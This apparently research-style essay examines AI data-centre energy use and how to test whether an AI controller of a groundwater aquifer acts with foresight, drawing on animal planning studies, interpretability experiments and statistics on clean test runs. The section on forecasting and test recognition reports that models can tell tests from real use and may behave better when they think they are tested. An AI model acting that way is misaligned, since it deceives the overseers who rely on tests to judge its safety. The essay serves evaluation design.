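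Data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, and demand from those focused on AI grew by 50%, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Meanwhile, the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the trade publication Enlit, which cites the IEA's work. If that applied to every task, a 50% rise in electricity use would mean about fifteen times as many tasks. But part of the growth comes from tasks that use more electricity, such as video generation, reasoning and agents, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. As with the boats, each task's share is tiny, and the damage depends on the total.

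Unlike the collapse of the fishery, this harm doesn't result from what the models decide. Companies choose how many data centres to build, where to put them, how to power them and whether to cool them with water from a local river or aquifer, and users choose how much to ask for. A model could save a little electricity by writing shorter answers, but its operator could then use the spare computers for other customers. Training a model to care about the climate would not change which power station supplies it. A model's electricity use also doesn't show whether it makes careful decisions, since a controller that spares the aquifer and one that drains it may run on identical computers.

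Agents that can rent computers or start other agents are a partial exception, because some of the electricity use depends on their choices. People still decide whether to give agents these abilities and how much they can spend.

Remedies therefore have to apply to companies and users. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests limits on data centres' energy use, "compute budgets" that restrict how much computing AI may use, and environmental taxes high enough that only AI applications with proportionate benefits remain worth running. A tax discourages waste, but total damage can keep rising if AI becomes profitable enough. A compute budget limits the amount of computing, though the resulting emissions still depend on whether the electricity comes from coal or wind. A cap on emissions would limit damage to the climate more directly, but it would have to cover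 every other source too, just as the aquifer's budget has to include farmers who use no AI.

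## What would show that a system acts with foresight

A shared cap protects an aquifer whatever its users' controllers are like. Anyone who wants to rely on a controller's own judgement needs evidence that it acts with foresight, meaning that it chooses an action because it represents the later consequences. Good behaviour alone is weak evidence. Suppose that a controller built on a language model could pump 40 units a year but pumps only 20, the amount that flows back. Several explanations would fit, and they predict different things once circumstances change:

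| Explanation | Why the controller pumps 20 | When it would pump a different amount |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Low pumping earned more reward in training | When the farm stops resembling the training farms |
| Fixed rule | A programmer limited the pumps to 20 | Never, even if the aquifer refilled twice as fast |
| Imitation | It has read many texts in which sensible people save water | When the wording becomes less alarming, even if the figures stay the same |
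| Test recognition | It has worked out that somebody is testing it | When it thinks that nobody is |
| Foresight | It predicts the dry aquifer, and the prediction counts against pumping 40 | When the distant consequences change |

A good habit or rule may be all a farm needs while conditions stay the same, but conditions will probably change over decades. If the yearly refill fell to 10 units, a controller following the fixed rule would empty the aquifer in a century while appearing careful the whole time.

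Tests such as SABENCH, VERIHARM-BENCH and GovSim record what agents do, which doesn't separate these explanations.

### Jays, ravens and crows

Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals. Scrub-jays that hide food and eat it later may be planning, or they may simply have an urge to hide things, since they also hide stones when they have no suitable food.

*Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* explains the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that animals other than humans can't imagine a future need and act on it. Evidence that an animal prepares for a need it doesn't feel at the time would refute the hypothesis. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test based on an Estonian tale, in which a girl dreams of pudding but can't eat any because she has no spoon. She puts a spoon under her pillow in case the dream returns. An animal passes the "spoon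 test" if it collects a tool in one place for a problem it will meet later in another, with nothing in sight to remind it.

Raby, Alexis and Dickinson (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, tested whether jays would prepare for a morning without food. The birds learned that they always got breakfast in one bedroom and never in another. During this time they had only powdered food, which they couldn't hide, so they couldn't learn that hiding food helped. One evening, when the eight birds were full, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole food items. The birds hid about 16 on average in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory.

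This is good evidence that the jays did more than hide food at random. It is weaker evidence that they imagined the next morning, because they might just hide food wherever they remember being hungry. Canada jays did not show the same behaviour, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*.

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) describes tests of five ravens on tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. The researchers then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they offered each bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the bird had chosen. The ravens picked the stone and later used it in 11 of 14 trials on average. After a 17-hour wait, they succeeded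 in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the bottle cap. When the tray also held a small treat, they still took the stone or cap in nearly three-quarters of trials. Four of the five birds succeeded the first time they faced such a choice, before they could have learned from its outcome.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a much simpler process could produce most of these results. In his computer model, things acquire value from whatever follows them:

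change in value = 0.2 × (value of what comes next − present value)

In Lind's model, the good food is worth 6 and the small treat 2. Each exchange moves the person's value a fifth of the way towards the food's, and the cap's value a fifth of the way towards the person's. The ravens had 35 rewarded exchanges in training, after which the cap would be worth nearly 6. A bird would therefore prefer it to the treat without any thought of the future. The simulated birds, like the real ones, chose best when they didn't have to wait, but the real ravens did better with the stone than the model predicted. Lind claims only that the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, not that ravens cannot plan.

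*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports results that are harder to explain in this way. The crows learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with a different device, so all three tools had earned them food. In the test, a crow saw either the stone device or the hook device. Five minutes later, out of sight of the device, it chose among five objects, and ten minutes after that it could use what it had taken. The stick had earned the most food in the stage before but was now useless. Three of the four crows chose correctly in 7, 7 and 9 of 10 trials, and the fourth in 3. Guessing would give 2. Boeckle and colleagues accept that some form of associative learning might still explain this. They suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the crow, to see whether it would take a piece of apple instead of a tool it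 could no longer use.

These studies suggest requirements for a test of a machine:

- the situation is new, so the machine can't just repeat what earned a reward before;
- nothing present at the moment of choice gives away the right answer;
- the right choice changes when the future changes and everything else stays the same;
- the machine gets no reward for right answers during the test, because it could learn them there.

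Novel situations are especially hard to arrange for language models. A raven's keepers know roughly what the bird has experienced, but a language model may have read about thousands of depleted aquifers.

### Plans inside neural networks

Machines have one advantage over ravens as subjects, which is that researchers can read and change almost everything that happens inside them.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the paper studies the network alone, which is given a position and immediately proposes a move. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. The paper tests whether the network represents the rook's later move when it proposes the sacrifice.

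The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square. The researchers slightly altered the position so that the winning move worked less well, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered position into the original. If the network's answer changed, those numbers must have mattered. Copying the square where the player's move after next would land (the rook's square, in this puzzle) had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential of the other squares, excluding two with an obvious role, was equivalent to cutting it only to about 37%. A small program trained to read that later move from the internal numbers was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it read an untrained copy of the network.

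The experiment used unusually difficult puzzles, all of which the network had solved, so it doesn't show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. They could read from the agent's internal activity which squares it would later step on and which way it would push each box. In some levels, it appeared to start with an obvious route, find that it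 wouldn't work and switch to a longer one. The plans also improved if the agent had to stand still for five steps before it moved.

To find out whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They then added the pattern for "never" on the short route and the pattern for a first step along the long one to the agent's internal activity. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of attempts, compared with 28–34% when they added random patterns. Making it push a box the long way worked in 56–81% of attempts, compared with 4–32% with random patterns.

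Language models also plan a little. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyme that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also inserted activity representing "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed 25 other poems. It ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often changing the whole line to suit it.

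Other language models seem to do less of this. Ma and Rui, in *Where’s the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activity of models in three families, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when writing. A representation of the future can therefore exist inside a model without affecting what it does. *What's the plan?* reports that researchers could change the rhyme by steering many different models. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that responds to an inserted plan doesn't necessarily form one by itself. Even large models seldom plan far ahead when they write couplets, according to *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*

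All these plans extend a few moves or words ahead, or at most to the end of a short game, and they serve the task. The Sokoban agent avoids trapping a box because it would then fail the level. It foresees irreversible damage, but it would have no reason to avoid breaking a vase that didn't affect its score.

### When a network ignores its own plan

A network can contain a plan and not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network had the right move but the network's final answer was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead worked normally, and in 97% of cases the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the right move higher. But the right move was usually a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safe, quiet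 moves. Steering the network away from this preference let it solve 71.7% of the puzzles.

In this case, the cautious moves came from something like a habit, while looking ahead favored the bold ones. An observer who took caution as a sign of foresight would have been wrong. A farmer could make the same mistake about a controller that always pumps gently.

### Forecasting skill and test recognition

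Accurate forecasts are also poor evidence of foresight, because a system can predict a harm without trying to prevent it. By October 2025, the best language models on ForecastBench, an ongoing contest to predict real events, were more accurate than the general public but less accurate than people with exceptional forecasting records. A model that correctly predicts a flood gets the same score whether or not it would do anything to prevent one. The contest also provides little evidence of how well models forecast events fifty years ahead, since nobody can score those predictions yet.

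A harder problem is that models can often tell when somebody is testing them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at telling the two apart.

An AI system can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is related to being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of their tests. Such a model would look safer in tests than it is in real use. The opposite error is also possible, since an agent might do something harmful in a test that it would not do elsewhere because it thinks the situation isn't real.

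### A test on the farm

A better test would keep the near future the same and change only what happens decades later. Suppose researchers give a language model a file about one of two kinds of farm and ask it to set the pumps to either 20 or 40 units a year. The setting will stay fixed until a public waterworks opens, and nobody else uses the groundwater.

The dry valley has an aquifer of 1,000 units, like the original farm's, and a canal will eventually replace the pumps. If the canal opens in year 30, pumping 40 units a year until then leaves 400 in the ground, and the aquifer is full again by year 60. If it opens in year 80, the same pumping ruins the aquifer in year 50. The controller is instructed to earn one point for each unit it delivers in the first year, so it gets 20 points instead of 40 if it spares the aquifer.

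In the wet valley, pumping less is the dangerous choice. Salty groundwater lies beneath the fields, and 40 units flow in every year. If the controller pumps only 20, the water rises until it reaches the roots in year 50 and ruins the soil. A drain will prevent this if it opens in year 30 but not if it opens in year 80. This controller earns one point for each unit it does not pump in the first year, because pumping uses electricity. If the drain opens late, the harmless choice again earns 20 fewer points than the harmful one.

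On each kind of farm, the two versions of the file differ by a single digit, and the first 30 years are the same whichever version the controller reads. The explanations predict different sets of choices:

| Explanation | Dry, canal in year 30 | Dry, canal in year 80 | Wet, drain in year 30 | Wet, drain in year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first year's points count | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Habit or rule of gentle pumping | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
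| Imitation of cautious text | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Foresight, with weight on distant damage | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

To separate imitation from a rule, researchers can make the wording more or less alarming without changing the figures. The controller's choices would change only if it were imitating. To detect test recognition, they can present the same choice in an obvious test and partway through a long day of ordinary work. A controller that recognises tests might match the last row in the test and the top row at work. This comparison will miss a controller that always acts as if it might be being tested.

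A controller could also match the last row with a rule of thumb such as "late dates are bad", so researchers should change the size of the aquifer too. With 2,000 units in the ground, pumping 40 would take 100 years to empty it, so a canal in year 80 arrives in time and the right setting goes back to 40. They should use many different farms, since a controller that guessed would get a set of four right once in 16 attempts. Some farms should involve an invented mineral or a kind of damage that no text describes.

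Before the controller chooses a setting, the researchers should ask it to forecast the state of the farm in year 60 under each one. If it then pumps 40, the forecast shows whether it failed to predict the ruined aquifer or predicted it and gave it too little weight. Half of the runs should leave the question out, because it might remind the controller of the danger, as a single sentence from the user did for the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested.

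The same set-up can measure how much the controller will give up to prevent the damage and how far ahead it looks. Researchers can increase what it must give up until it stops making the harmless choice. They can also enlarge the aquifer so that the damage comes in year 100 or 200, and postpone the canal to match. A controller that prevents the aquifer's ruin in year 50 but not in year 200 has a horizon between 50 and 200 years, at least when it must give up that much.

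If the researchers have access to the model's internal activity, they can use the method from the chess experiments. They would copy the activity for the "30" in one file into a run with the other file. If the controller's choice depends on the date, both the choice and the forecast should change. This would be stronger evidence than behaviour alone, although tracing how the date affects the choice in a large language model would be difficult.

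A harder version would omit the aquifer's size from the file and let the controller give up two points for a survey. A controller that gave no weight to groundwater would have no reason to request one.

A controller that passed every version of the test would show that predicted damage decades away can change its choices, even when avoiding that damage means giving something up. It could still fail when it faces a danger that nobody thought to include.

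### How many clean runs would be enough

Suppose the controller goes through n independent runs and causes no harm in any of them. The true rate of harm, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is approximately

p = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without causing harm, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harm is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs show only that the rate is below about 3%, and it takes about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one run causes harm, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and researchers would need about 47,000 runs in total to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

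Even one harmful decision in 10,000 may be too many. A controller that makes one decision a day makes about 18,000 in fifty years, so at that rate it would cause harm nearly twice on average.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand runs on copies of one farm with different names are closer to one independent run than to 30,000. If the controller detects that it is being tested, the runs limit only how often it does harm during tests, and its rate of harm on real farms remains unknown.

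### Why nobody can observe the decades in advance

The 3/n rule makes it impractical to rule out slow damage by direct observation. To show that a controller has less than a 1% chance of ruining an aquifer within fifty years, researchers would have to run it on about 300 farms for fifty years without ruining an aquifer, and by then nobody would still be using the model they had tested. Watching 15,000 farms for one year would give the same 15,000 years of operation, but it wouldn't show what happens by year 50, because every aquifer would still be nearly full.

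A simulation can run through fifty years in seconds and repeat them thousands of times with different weather. It is the only practical way to find out how a controller behaves after decades of its own decisions, including whether its stored notes deteriorate. But it contains only the kinds of damage its programmers knew about, and it can't show how real farmers, neighbours and governments would respond to the controller over that time.

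Historical cases involve real rock and real delays, so they can include effects that the programmers missed. Researchers could give a controller the well records of a valley where heavy pumping later compacted the aquifer, end the records before anyone noticed the compaction, and ask how much to pump. But a language model may have been trained on accounts of what happened, in which case a good answer would show memory rather than foresight. Changing the names and mixing in valleys where similar pumping did no lasting damage both help.

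The historical record is selective, because people tend to study the places where something went wrong. It also includes no case in which a thousand copies of one program controlled a valley's pumps. Researchers could prevent a model from remembering the outcome by training it only on text written before the damage came to light, but that model would have much less general knowledge, so its answers would be weak evidence about the systems farmers would use.
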